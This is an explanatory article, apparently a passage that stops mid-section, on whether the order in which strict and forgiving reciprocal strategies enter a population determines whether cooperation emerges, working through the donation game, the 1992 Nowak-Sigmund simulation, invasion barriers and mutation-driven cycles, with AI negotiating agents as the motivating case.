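# Does the order in which AI agent strategies enter a population decide whether cooperation emerges?

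## The repeated game, the strategies and three meanings of "order"

Evolutionary game theory studies how ways of behaving spread through a population when the payoff from each depends on what everyone else is doing. Much of it concerns situations in which two parties would both do well by helping each other, but each would do better still by taking the help and giving none. Biologists and economists modeled this problem with animals, people and firms in mind, but it now arises between AI agents as well. Walmart uses an autonomous platform to negotiate with suppliers, and AI agents have begun to negotiate legal contracts with one another, according to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes retail price negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2% more than if the agents had been equally capable.

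Suppose that a purchasing agent from one developer and a sales agent from another deal with each other every week. Each week, either agent can help the other, for example by giving honest notice of a shortage, or can accept the other's help and give none in return. Their behavior depends on how each responds to the other's past conduct. It also depends on which ways of responding are already common among the agents they meet, since developers will tend to keep those that earn well and drop those that don't. In several well-known simulations of this situation, strict reciprocators first spread among defectors, and forgiving reciprocators later replaced the strict ones. The norms of the first widely deployed agents matter a great deal if cooperation depends on that order, but much less if the order is an accident of the simulations.

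### The donation game

The donation game reduces such dealings to two numbers. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, with b greater than c. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. Both players choose at the same moment. With b = 3 and c = 1 the payoffs are these, the row player's first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
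| **Agent defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a single encounter, an agent does better by defecting, whatever its partner does. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 in both cases. The partner can reason the same way, so both defect and get 0, although both would get 2 if they cooperated. Any game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma.

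Repetition can remove the advantage of defecting, provided that the partner responds to earlier moves. Let w be the probability that the two meet again after any given round, and suppose the partner copies the agent's last move. An agent that defects once saves 1 now and, if there is a next round, loses the 3 that the partner would have given it. Defecting therefore leaves the agent worse off on average once w exceeds c/b, which is one third here. The end also has to be uncertain. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

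Repetition does not make cooperation inevitable, though. Two players who always defect are also each doing the best they can against the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the general result, known as the folk theorem, that any frequency of mutual cooperation, from never to always, can occur in some equilibrium of the repeated game. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that equilibrium analysis therefore cannot predict which outcome a population will reach. Researchers simulate populations to find out, and they must choose a starting point for each simulation.

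### Strategies as points on a square

The simplest strategies with any memory look only at the partner's last move. A reactive strategy (p, q) cooperates with probability p after the partner cooperated and with probability q after the partner defected. LaPorte and Nowak (2023), in *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, draw every such strategy as a point on a square, with p along one side and q along the other. Four of them recur throughout the literature:

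| Strategy | (p, q) | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | (0, 0) | Never cooperates |
| Always cooperate | (1, 1) | Cooperates whatever the partner did |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0) | Copies the partner's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat | (1, q), with q between 0 and 1 − c/b | Returns all cooperation and forgives some defections |

A strict strategy has a low q and a forgiving one a higher q; both have a high p, so both reward cooperation. Strictness in this sense is enforcement, meaning that the player withholds cooperation from those who defected. Paying extra to harm a defector is costly punishment, a different thing. (Win-stay, lose-shift, another famous strategy, has no place on the square because it also takes the player's own last move into account.)

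Wolfe and Plotkin show how to calculate the upper limit on generosity. A reactive partner cooperates with probability p after the other player cooperates and q after the other player defects. Each extra act of cooperation towards such a partner costs c and brings back b(p − q) on average, so cooperating more raises a player's payoff when the partner's p − q is greater than c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third, so a player with p = 1 can have a q of up to two thirds before its partners do better by defecting and relying on its forgiveness.

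The strategies that pass this test fill a triangle in the tit-for-tat corner, which covers about 22% of the square at these payoffs. LaPorte and Nowak call this triangle the cooperative region. When the residents' strategy lies inside it, a newcomer earns more than the residents if its strategy produces more cooperation among its own kind than theirs does. When the residents' strategy lies outside it, a newcomer earns more if its strategy produces less cooperation than theirs.

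This can happen even when the newcomer earns less than its opponent in every match. The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* pairs a "generous reciprocator" at (0.9, 0.3) with a "suspicious reciprocator" at (0.7, 0.1). Over a long match, the generous player cooperates in 9 rounds out of 16 and the suspicious one in 7. With b = 3 and c = 1, the suspicious player earns 1.25 a round and the generous one 0.75. But suspicious players earn only 0.5 a round against each other, so a lone generous player among them earns more than they do, and its strategy spreads.

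Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, with 14 and then 63 entries. Neither tournament included noise. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) re-ran the second tournament 25,000 times from the surviving code. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repetitions, and they found that the mix of entries was especially favourable to it.

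### What one mistake does

Noise means that players sometimes carry out a move wrongly or observe one wrongly. Suppose two tit-for-tat agents are cooperating, and agent A defects by mistake in round 2:

| Round | Agent A | Agent B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | defects (mistake) | cooperates | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | −1 | 3 |
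| 4 | defects | cooperates | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | −1 | 3 |

From round 3 on, both agents follow their rule perfectly. In round 3, A copies B's cooperation while B copies A's mistake, and they take turns defecting from then on. Each averages 1 a round instead of 2. Only another mistake can break the pattern, and it may make things worse. If the agent whose turn it is to cooperate defects instead, both defect until the next mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in a very long game, two error-prone tit-for-tat players earn no more than two players who choose at random. Making mistakes rarer does not help, because the damage from each then lasts proportionately longer.

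Forgiveness repairs this. If both agents forgive a defection with probability one third, a single mistake leads to two retaliatory defections on average before cooperation resumes. If they forgive with probability two thirds, it leads to half of one. The price is exposure to defectors. The long-run payoffs per round, for very rare mistakes and a generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3, show both sides of the bargain:

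| Payoff to the row strategy | against always defect | against tit-for-tat | against generous tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Generous tit-for-tat** | −1/3 | 2 | 2 |

Tit-for-tat loses almost nothing to defectors but scores poorly when paired with itself. Generous tit-for-tat scores well with strategies that reciprocate, but its generosity also benefits any defector it meets.

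### How a strategy spreads

Models of reciprocity have two time scales, which *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* separates explicitly. On the short time scale, players with fixed strategies play repeated rounds. On the long one, they change their strategies based on their payoffs. Most of the disagreement between models comes from the long time scale.

In the classic simulations, successful strategies spread by reproduction or copying. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, gives a recent version of the copying rule. A player adopts the strategy of a randomly chosen role model with a probability that rises with the role model's payoff relative to the player's own. The probability is one half when their payoffs are equal, and a parameter called the intensity of selection sets how steeply it rises. Occasionally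 the player instead picks a strategy at random, which represents mutation.

In individual learning, agents adjust their strategies without copying others. Each of Wolfe and Plotkin's agents works out which small change to its own p and q would raise its payoff fastest against the current population, then takes a step in that direction. Agents can reach a strategy that no one uses yet, but only gradually, starting from one already in use.

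AI agents can also change strategy because a developer replaces the model that runs them, and thousands may then switch on the same day. The older literature has no exact counterpart to this. The closest is a suggestion by the political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that players in social settings presumably switch to whichever strategy scored highest. Under that rule, only the top strategy grows, even if others score above average.

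The number of agents that switch at once matters because some strategies do well only when they are common. The invasion barrier is the share of the population that a new strategy must exceed before it earns more than the established one. With the payoffs in the last table, generous tit-for-tat has a barrier of 25% against defectors, because below that share it loses more to them than it gains from playing its own kind. Tit-for-tat loses so little to defectors that its barrier is only about 1% when mistakes occur in 1% of rounds. Once tit-for-tat is established, generous tit-for-tat faces no barrier, because a single generous player earns 2 while the tit-for-tat players earn 1.

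So by the arithmetic alone, cooperation has a better chance if strict strategies enter before forgiving ones, at least when newcomers arrive a few at a time. But a developer whose agents make up a third of a market could give generous tit-for-tat the share it needs to spread in a single release.

A strategy that starts below its barrier dies out in an infinitely large population, but in a small one it may spread by chance. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues model a population of fixed size N. One player at a time reproduces, with better odds for higher earners, and its offspring replaces a random member. They calculate the fixation probability, which is the chance that a single newcomer's strategy takes over the whole population. A strategy with no advantage or disadvantage has a fixation probability of 1/N, so selection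 favours a newcomer whose chance is higher than that. Tit-for-tat's chance can exceed 1/N in a population of defectors even though it starts below its barrier.

### Three claims about order

The claim that strict strategies "pave the way" for forgiving ones can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

A claim about order may be a claim about **succession**, meaning that strict strategies become common first and then give way to forgiving ones. This is the easiest of the three claims to support, because it requires only a record of each strategy's share over time, from enough runs to tell how regular the sequence is. But the sequence alone is weak evidence about causes. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, every population passes through a phase of minimal forgiveness, including those that end at always defect, so an early strict phase does not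 guarantee lasting cooperation.

The stronger claim is that strict strategies are **necessary** for cooperation. Testing it requires removing them, leaving everything else unchanged and running the model again, because observing a succession, however often, can't show that cooperation would have failed without them. The 1992 simulations by Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund allow roughly this comparison. Most runs ended at always defect, but the outcome changed when one of the starting strategies was very close to tit-for-tat. A removal experiment still only covers the model it uses. Cooperation might start in another way with larger groups of newcomers, a different learning rule or a richer set of strategies, and one clear case of it starting among defectors without strict strategies would refute the general claim. The experimenter also has to decide beforehand how low q must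 be for a strategy to count as strict, because otherwise almost any successful reciprocator could be called strict afterwards.

**History dependence** means that the same strategies under the same rules reach different lasting outcomes depending on the starting mix or the order of entry. Testing for it requires varying the start or the order, holding the rest fixed, and running long enough to distinguish a lasting difference from a delay. LaPorte and Nowak describe an example in which strategies can change only by tiny steps. A population that begins inside the cooperative region stays there, and its p and q rise until it reaches generous tit-for-tat, while one that begins outside ends at or close to defection. But when newcomers can come from anywhere on the square, and chance occasionally lets one take over regardless of payoff, the population has the same long-run distribution of strategies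 wherever it began.

Even when newcomers are random, a population's starting strategies can affect the outcome over any useful time scale. Nowak's 2026 simulations include snowdrift games, in which a player's best move is the opposite of its partner's. In many of these games, players earn the highest joint payoff by taking turns. Populations that remembered one round and started from random strategies often got stuck inefficiently holding the same unequal roles for long stretches. Strategies that swapped roles every round could not then invade, a problem Nowak calls the "Hold-trap". Populations that started with swapping kept it and earned the maximum payoff. Strategies that remembered two rounds also avoided the trap.

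He found no such trap in the prisoner's dilemmas. Large populations with frequent mutation reached the maximum payoff from each kind of start he tried. In his donation-game runs, defectors lasted until mutation produced strategies resembling tit-for-tat, which then invaded in clusters. These reciprocators may well have been necessary there, but the starting mix made no lasting difference because random mutation would supply them sooner or later. AI agents have no such guaranteed supply, because which strategies arrive, and when, depends largely on what a limited number of developers choose to release.

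## The 1992 simulation in which tit-for-tat opened the way for generosity

Before Nowak and Sigmund studied forgiveness, Molander (1985) had shown in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage that noise does to tit-for-tat, without exposing a player to exploitation. But a strategy that would benefit everyone if all used it may still never spread. In Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, an interview with Nowak and Sigmund, Sigmund says it was easy to show that generous tit-for-tat was best for a group, and that they wanted to know whether evolution would produce it. They published their answer in *Nature* in 1992 as *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations*.

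### How the model worked

Nowak and Sigmund scattered 100 reactive strategies at random over the square of p and q and gave each 1% of the population. Every strategy played every other in an infinitely long game, so the opening move made no difference. They used the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments, in which two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma but not quite a donation game, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, whereas in a donation game it saves c in both cases.

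The noise came from the strategies themselves. Grim (1996) stresses in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner’s Dilemma* that no strategy in the model could have a p or q of exactly 0 or 1. So "tit-for-tat" there means something like (0.99, 0.01), and "always defect" something like (0.01, 0.01).

After each generation, the model multiplied every strategy's share by its average payoff and divided the result by the population's average payoff. A strategy with 1% of the population that earned 3 points a round when the average was 2 would have 1.5% in the next generation. This rule can't create a strategy that was missing at the start. It also never removes one completely, because a share can keep shrinking without reaching zero.

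### What happened in the runs

In most runs, the strategies nearest to (0, 0) grew and all the others dwindled. A calculation with the same payoffs shows why defectors do so well at first. Against a random partner from the square, always defect averages 3 points a round, because the partner forgives half of its defections and it earns 5 points each time. Tit-for-tat averages about 2.2 against the same partners. Defectors exploit players with a high q, and a random population has many of them.

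The runs that ended in cooperation started with a strategy at or very close to tit-for-tat, either by chance or because Nowak and Sigmund had added it. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) reprints their figure of one such run, with 99 random strategies plus (0.99, 0.01). The early generations look almost exactly like those of a failed run. Defectors multiply, and the reciprocators seem to have disappeared. But the defectors eliminate the players they exploit. Soon they meet mostly each other and earn about 1 point a round, while the few remaining tit-for-tat players earn 2.25 when they meet each other. Tit-for-tat then spreads, slowly at first, and drives the defectors out. The strategy closest to (1, 1/3), a generous tit-for-tat, soon replaces it, and after that nothing changes. Discover puts tit-for-tat's rise at about 100 generations and its replacement at about 300.

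Others have repeated the run with evenly spaced strategies instead of random ones. Grim used 121 strategies at intervals of 0.1 and followed them for 12,000 generations. Tit-for-tat had nearly eliminated the defectors by generation 250. It was then replaced by (0.99, 0.1), followed by (0.99, 0.2) and finally (0.99, 0.3), each becoming clearly dominant before the next began to rise. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a run with 225 strategies at intervals of 0.07, in which the dominant strategy's q rose from 0.08 through 0.15, 0.22 and 0.29 to 0.36. Both runs stopped at the available strategy closest to q = 1/3. They are good evidence that the succession is regular once it starts, but weaker evidence of how often it starts, since an even grid that reaches into the corners always includes (0.99, 0.01), which is close to tit-for-tat.

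The better evidence on that point comes from a programming error. Nowak had written his own random number generator for the first simulations, which he and Sigmund ran on his laptop over Christmas. Generous strategies won every time. When he moved the work to a proper computer at Oxford, he found that the generator had been biased and had supplied some strategies, including tit-for-tat, too often. With a corrected generator, always defect consistently won. After what Discover calls "two black weeks", he and Sigmund noticed that as little as 1% tit-for-tat in the starting population reversed the result.

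This comes close to testing whether tit-for-tat was necessary in this model, because the rules and the kind of random sample stayed the same and only the supply of tit-for-tat changed. In the interview, Sigmund says categorically that generous tit-for-tat isn't strong enough to bring about the change by itself, and that only another very strict retaliator could replace tit-for-tat.

Nowak and Sigmund concluded that tit-for-tat was "the pivot, rather than the aim" of evolution towards cooperation. It has to be present at the start, though a tiny amount is enough. It becomes common in the middle of the run, and only a trace is left at the end. Sigmund compares it to a police force that dies out after doing its work. The comparison is a little misleading, because a police force has to be paid for, while tit-for-tat only withholds help from defectors and so avoids what it would lose by helping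 them. Forgiving players lose more among defectors than tit-for-tat does.

### Why forgiving players could not start alone

The donation game makes it possible to calculate how heavy that cost is. Suppose that a share x of the population plays (1, q) and the rest always defects, that nobody makes mistakes, and that the matches are very long. Two forgiving players cooperate throughout and earn b − c each. When a forgiving player meets a defector, it cooperates in a fraction q of the rounds, so it loses cq a round and the defector gains bq. Two defectors earn nothing. The average payoffs are therefore:

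- forgiving player: x(b − c) − (1 − x)cq
- defector: xbq

Setting the two equal and solving for x gives the invasion barrier:

x* = cq / [(b − c)(1 − q)]

The formula balances two quantities. Against a defector, a forgiving player scores cq less than another defector would. Against a forgiving partner, it scores b − c − bq more than a defector would. For b = 3, c = 1 and q = 1/3, these differences are 1/3 and 1. One forgiving partner therefore offsets three defectors, so the forgiving group needs to be a quarter of the population.

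| q | Loss with a defector as partner | Lead with a forgiving partner | Barrier x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.70 | 5.6% |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |

As forgiveness (q) increases, the group's members lose more to each defector and defectors gain more from each member, so the barrier rises increasingly fast. A larger benefit from cooperation lowers the barrier. At q = 1/3, it is 12.5% if b is five times c, and 50% if b is only twice c.

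In the 1992 simulation, each strategy started with 1% of the population. A strategy that rare can spread among pure defectors only if its q is at most about 2%, both in this donation game and with Axelrod's payoffs. With Axelrod's payoffs, generous tit-for-tat (1, 1/3) needs a third of the population to spread, about thirty times its starting share. This would explain why only strategies very close to tit-for-tat could turn a run around.

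### The upper limit on forgiveness

The barrier reaches 100% at q = 1 − c/b, which is two thirds in the table. At that level of forgiveness, a defector facing a forgiving partner earns bq = b − c, the same as a forgiving player earns with that partner. Above that level, defectors earn more than forgiving players whatever the mix, so no group of forgiving players is large enough to spread. A single defection also starts to raise a player's payoff at this point, which lies on the edge of the cooperative region that LaPorte and Nowak describe.

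In other prisoner's dilemmas, single and permanent defection become advantageous at different levels of forgiveness (q). With Axelrod's payoffs, a single defection gains 2 points and loses 3 if the partner retaliates, so it raises the defector's score on average once q is above 1/3. Permanent defection against a forgiving partner earns 1 + 4q points per round, which beats the 3 for mutual cooperation only when q is above 1/2. Selection stops favouring more forgiveness at q = 1/3, where the population is still safe from always defect. This is why the 1992 runs settled near 1/3 and stayed there.

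The safety margin depends on the payoffs. The lecture notes *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies* work through the 1992 model and then vary it, adding a tiny mutation rate so that no strategy disappears for good. One variant gives 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, 6 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 to that cooperator. Mutual defection then gives a fairly good payoff, and the two limits switch order. Occasional defection isn't advantageous until q passes 1/2, but permanent defection is already advantageous above 1/3. Selection can therefore make a population generous enough for always defect to return. The notes describe the cycle that can follow, in which defectors rise again, tit-for-tat replaces them, and more generous variants replace tit-for-tat.

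In two other variants, a single defection gains more than retaliation can take back in the next round, so no amount of forgiveness is safe. The outcomes reported in the notes include runs in which several strategies coexist and runs in which tit-for-tat never suppresses always defect. The 1992 simulation produced one clean succession with one set of payoffs, in which tit-for-tat suppressed defectors and a more generous strategy then replaced it, but these two steps don't always occur together.

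### Why mistakes make tit-for-tat give way

The shift from tit-for-tat to generosity depends entirely on noise, meaning the mistakes players make. Grim points out that if the 1992 sample had included a tit-for-tat that never made mistakes, it could have taken over and stayed. A generous player earns exactly as much against such a strategy as the strategy earns against itself, so generosity has no advantage and can't spread by selection.

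With 1% noise, tit-for-tat becomes (0.99, 0.01) and always defect becomes (0.01, 0.01). In the same donation game, with b = 3 and c = 1, a tit-for-tat player now cooperates with a defector in about 2% of rounds, partly by mistake and partly because it returns the defector's accidental cooperation. The defector cooperates in 1%. Against a defector, tit-for-tat therefore earns about 0.01 less per round than another defector would. Against another tit-for-tat player, it earns about 0.95 more per round than a defector would. One such partner makes up for almost a hundred defectors, so the barrier is about 1%. The barrier shrinks as noise falls, to about 0.1% if mistakes occur in one round out of a thousand.

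Its weakness appears after it has won, when retaliation for mistakes holds its players to an average of 1.0 a round with each other.

Now a single player with the strategy (0.99, 1/3) enters this population. Call its rate of cooperation z and its partner's y:

- z = 0.99y + (1 − y)/3
- y = 0.99z + 0.01(1 − z)

The solution is z ≈ 0.954 and y ≈ 0.944, so the newcomer earns 3 × 0.944 − 0.954, or about 1.88 a round. Its tit-for-tat partner earns slightly more from the match, about 1.92 a round, but tit-for-tat players play nearly all their matches against each other and earn only 1.0 a round in those. The newcomer's strategy therefore spreads from a single player.

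The same calculation for other values of q, all with p = 0.99, shows how the two stages favour opposite strategies:

| q | Share needed to invade defectors | Payoff of a lone player among tit-for-tat | Payoff among its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (tit-for-tat) | 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 1.68 | 1.82 |
| 1/3 | 26% | 1.88 | 1.94 |
| 1/2 | 52% | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| 2/3 | no share is enough | 1.93 | 1.97 |

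More forgiveness makes it harder for a strategy to enter a population of defectors, but raises its payoff among tit-for-tat players. Forgiveness has no upper limit at this stage, and even a player that tries to cooperate in every round earns 1.95 against tit-for-tat players. A strategy can be too forgiving only once forgiving players are common enough to exploit. In the 1992 runs, hardly any exploiters were left by then, but in later models new strategies keep arriving, which gives exploiters another chance.

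The table also shows that a little forgiveness brings most of the benefit. Raising q from 0.01 to 0.1 increases a strategy's payoff against its own kind from 1.00 to 1.82, and raising it further to one third adds only 0.12. If "strict" means unforgiving enough to enter the population in a small group, a strategy with q = 0.1 is still fairly strict, and it gets about nine tenths of the benefit of full cooperation.

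Barriers of this kind help explain why most random samples failed. For any reactive strategy that cooperates more with its own kind than defectors do with theirs, the barrier is c(1 − r)/[(b − c)r], which depends on the strategy only through the difference r = p − q. An entrant with 1% of the population needs an r of about 0.98. Only a few percent of random samples of 100 strategies contain one with an r that high. The actual rate of successful runs was probably higher, because several strategies with a slightly lower r can support each other.

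In Grim's run, each of the 121 strategies began with about 0.8% of the population, and tit-for-tat fell to a little over half of its starting share before it recovered. With Axelrod's payoffs and 1% noise, tit-for-tat needs about 0.8% of the population to spread among pure defectors, so at its lowest point it was well below that share and could not have recovered on its own. Other strategies with a low q, which returned at least part of the cooperation they received, must have made up the difference. A strict minority was essential in that run, but it did not have to be a single strategy.

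### How close the forgiving strategies came to vanishing

Tit-for-tat survived until the defectors ran out of victims because its share of the population shrank so slowly. In a population made up almost entirely of defectors, with Axelrod's payoffs and 1% noise, its share falls by about 1% a generation. The share of the generous strategy (0.99, 0.3) falls by about 29% a generation, which reduces it to a trillionth of its starting value in about 80 generations.

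The same thing happened in Grim's run. Tit-for-tat lost less than half of its starting share, while (0.99, 0.1) fell to a hundredth of its starting share, (0.99, 0.2) to less than a millionth and (0.99, 0.3) to less than a trillionth. He calculates that the population would need hundreds of trillions of players for even one (0.99, 0.3) player to survive this phase, and tens of thousands for one (0.99, 0.1) player. The final winner survived only because the update rule allows a trillionth of a share to persist and grow back.

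According to the original caption of the 1992 paper, which Brembs reprints, strategies with very low frequencies may disappear from the plot but remain in the computation. Brembs writes instead that the simulation discarded strategies whose share fell below a threshold, which would have removed generous tit-for-tat from many runs before it could spread. The caption is more reliable, and it fits what Grim found.

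The near-extinctions also explain why forgiveness increased in neat steps. Among tit-for-tat players, (0.99, 0.3) grows faster than (0.99, 0.1), by about 30% a generation against 25%. It came later in Grim's run because the defectors had reduced it to a far smaller remnant, which gave (0.99, 0.1) a head start of at least ten-billionfold. The payoffs don't require a population to pass through q = 0.1 and q = 0.2 on the way to 0.3. If a few players with q = 0.3 had entered after tit-for-tat had won, they could have replaced it directly.

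Tit-for-tat's place before all of them is not an accident in the same way. The order would matter even more in a finite population than in the model, because forgiving players present from the start would die out before tit-for-tat had displaced the defectors, and someone would have to reintroduce them.

### When the strict stage is unnecessary

All of this assumes that forgiving players start out rare. If a group playing (1, 1/3) enters a population of defectors with a share of 20%, in the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and no errors, its members average a payoff of 0.13 a round and the defectors 0.20, so the group shrinks until it vanishes. With a share of 30%, its members average 0.37 and the defectors 0.30, so the group grows until it replaces them, without any tit-for-tat players. The threshold for growth is a share of 25%, and a noise level of 1% raises it only to 26%.

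The other players present can shift this line for a while. Suppose the group makes up 30% of the population, defectors 60%, and players who always cooperate 10%. The group and the defectors now both average 0.60, because the defectors can also exploit the unconditional cooperators. But the unconditional cooperators average just 0.20, so their share falls, and as they disappear the forgiving group pulls ahead. A simulation that began like this would look bad for cooperation at first, much as the successful runs in 1992 did, but cooperation would recover without tit-for-tat.

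Tit-for-tat players can also reduce the share that forgiving players need to outearn defectors, without taking over first. When mistakes are very rare, forgiving players with q = 1/3 earn more than defectors if seven times tit-for-tat's share plus four times their own exceeds 100%. On their own, they need more than 25% of the population. They need a little over 16% if tit-for-tat has 5%, and more than 7.5% if it has 10%. Once tit-for-tat has a seventh of the population, even a single forgiving player earns more than the defectors. Once it has a quarter, that player also earns more than the tit-for-tat players. Tit-for-tat therefore dominated the published runs for longer than necessary, because the forgiving strategies had to grow back from almost nothing.

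A strict strategy had to come first in the 1992 model because every strategy entered with about 1% of the population and met partners at random, and only near-perfect tit-for-tat could spread from that small a share. Order matters in this way when forgiving strategies enter with too small a share to spread. The share they need is smaller if they form clusters and deal mostly with each other.

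## What changes when new strategies keep arriving at random

The 1992 simulation added no new strategies after the start, so a random sample that lacked a near copy of tit-for-tat could never gain one. Most later models keep adding new strategies. A population of defectors will then eventually meet tit-for-tat, whatever happened at the start, and a cooperative population will eventually meet a strategy that can end its cooperation. Given enough time, the order in which the first few strategies entered should stop making a difference.

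### One newcomer at a time

Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, use the standard model of this kind. It has four steps:

1. Everyone in a population of N players uses the same strategy.
2. One player switches to a different strategy. If there are n strategies in all, each of the n − 1 alternatives is equally likely.
3. Players reproduce and replace one another, with better odds for higher earners, until either everyone uses the new strategy or nobody does.
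4. The next newcomer appears, and the process starts again.

In the model, mutation is rare enough for step 3 to finish before the next newcomer arrives, so the population jumps from one uniform state to another. If everyone uses strategy A, the chance that the next newcomer converts them to B is B's fixation probability among A players, divided by n − 1.

None of these chances is zero, since luck can spread even a strategy that earns less. If two populations follow the same rules but one starts with always defect and the other with tit-for-tat, each will keep switching strategies, and at some point both will be using the same one. From then on, both have the same chances of moving to any other strategy. The long-run share of time a population spends on each strategy therefore doesn't depend on where it started. Fudenberg and Imhof (2008) study a broad class of copying rules for which a little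 mutation has this effect.

In LaPorte and Nowak's model, each new strategy has a small chance of taking over regardless of its payoff. Without that chance, there is no unique long-run distribution, and the starting point can matter forever.

### A cycle that starts with tit-for-tat

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found that a finite population with three strategies moved from always defect to tit-for-tat, then to always cooperate, and back to always defect. A later paper, *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010), gives a mathematical account of how randomness in a finite population sustains these cycles.

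Tit-for-tat first becomes established among defectors, as it did in the 1992 study. Unconditional cooperators then do better than tit-for-tat players. The 2005 model deducts a small amount from tit-for-tat's payoff for its greater complexity, and in later versions tit-for-tat loses payoff by retaliating for mistakes. Once everyone cooperates unconditionally, a single defector earns more than anyone else.

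Baek and colleagues quantified this cycle for a population of 100 players, with mistakes in 1% of moves and a fourth strategy that does the opposite of what its partner last did. A lone tit-for-tat player takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.013, compared with 0.01 if selection had no effect. Selection therefore helps tit-for-tat slightly, but it doesn't favour either of the other two newcomers. Always defect still holds the population 61.9% of the time in the long run. A tit-for-tat player among defectors gains nothing until it meets another tit-for-tat player, whereas a single unconditional cooperator has an advantage among tit-for-tat players, as does a single defector among unconditional cooperators.

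The direction of the cycle doesn't determine how long each stage lasts. In the 2005 model, a population could spend nearly all of its time on tit-for-tat. In *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (2007), Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak analysed the same three strategies in infinitely long games with mistakes, and found that large populations spend nearly all of their time on always defect. They proved that tit-for-tat's chance of taking over from the defectors falls exponentially as the population grows, while the chances for the other two steps of the cycle stay above a fixed minimum. This happens because tit-for-tat has a small invasion barrier, the share of the population it must reach before selection favours it. If the barrier is 1%, one newcomer among 100 players is enough to reach it, but in a population of a million, 10,000 players would have to adopt tit-for-tat by luck.

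The choice of strategies also affects the result. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) object that two of the three strategies in the cycle are cooperative, so cooperation would be common even if payoffs hardly mattered. When they included every strategy that responds to the partner's last move, cooperation still evolved but was noticeably less common.

A strict strategy comes first each time this cycle repeats. In the four-strategy version, it is also the only newcomer that selection favours among defectors. But it doesn't need to be present at the start, and if a tit-for-tat player arrives at a bad moment and dies out, the only effect is a delay.

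### Newcomers from the whole square

In 2010 Lorens Imhof and Nowak let newcomers use any reactive strategy, drawn uniformly from the square of possible p and q values. Baek and colleagues ran the same process, starting from defectors. When cooperating meant giving up little, the populations that lasted were either near always defect or along the edge of the square that contains generous tit-for-tat. Generous populations resisted defectors until their players drifted towards unconditional cooperation, which defectors could exploit.

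The balance between cooperation and defection depends on the cost of cooperating. Baek and colleagues found that weak selection most favours a generous strategy if the cost is less than a quarter of the benefit, and the always-defect strategy if it is more than two fifths. In between, it most favours a strategy that seldom cooperates. LaPorte and Nowak solved their version exactly and found that, when one newcomer in 10,000 takes over regardless of payoff, cooperation is more common than defection only if the cost is below about 0.225 times the benefit.

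The running example with b = 3 and c = 1 fails that test. A population that began with generous tit-for-tat would be safe from a lone defector, as the earlier calculations show, but it would still spend most of the long run defecting. The right initial strategies would give it a period of cooperation, but these averages don't measure how long that period would last.

Baek and colleagues also found that when the cost of cooperating is high, populations restricted to the four pure strategies cooperate slightly more than populations that can use the whole square. With only four strategies, one in three newcomers to a population of defectors is tit-for-tat. Suitable strategies are rarer on the full square, where the cooperative region shrinks from 22% of the area in the running example to 8% when the cost is three fifths of the benefit. Strict reciprocators still help there, but cooperation is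 limited because they rarely arrive.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own last move if the partner cooperated and switches if the partner defected. Suppose two such players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. In the next round, that player defects again because its partner cooperated, and the partner switches to defecting. After this one round of mutual defection, both switch back to cooperating.

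The strategy also prevents the drift toward unconditional cooperation that undermines tit-for-tat. If it defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it keeps defecting and collecting the benefit, so unconditional cooperators can't spread. Its weakness is that it cooperates with a constant defector every second round, as often as a reactive strategy with q = 1/2 does.

Imhof and colleagues used it for something close to the removal experiment that a claim of necessity calls for. They compared large populations with and without tit-for-tat:

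- **Always defect, always cooperate and win-stay, lose-shift:** the population settles on win-stay, lose-shift if b is more than 3 times c and selection is weak. With strong selection the threshold rises to about 3.6.
- **The same three plus tit-for-tat:** the threshold falls to 2, however strong selection is.

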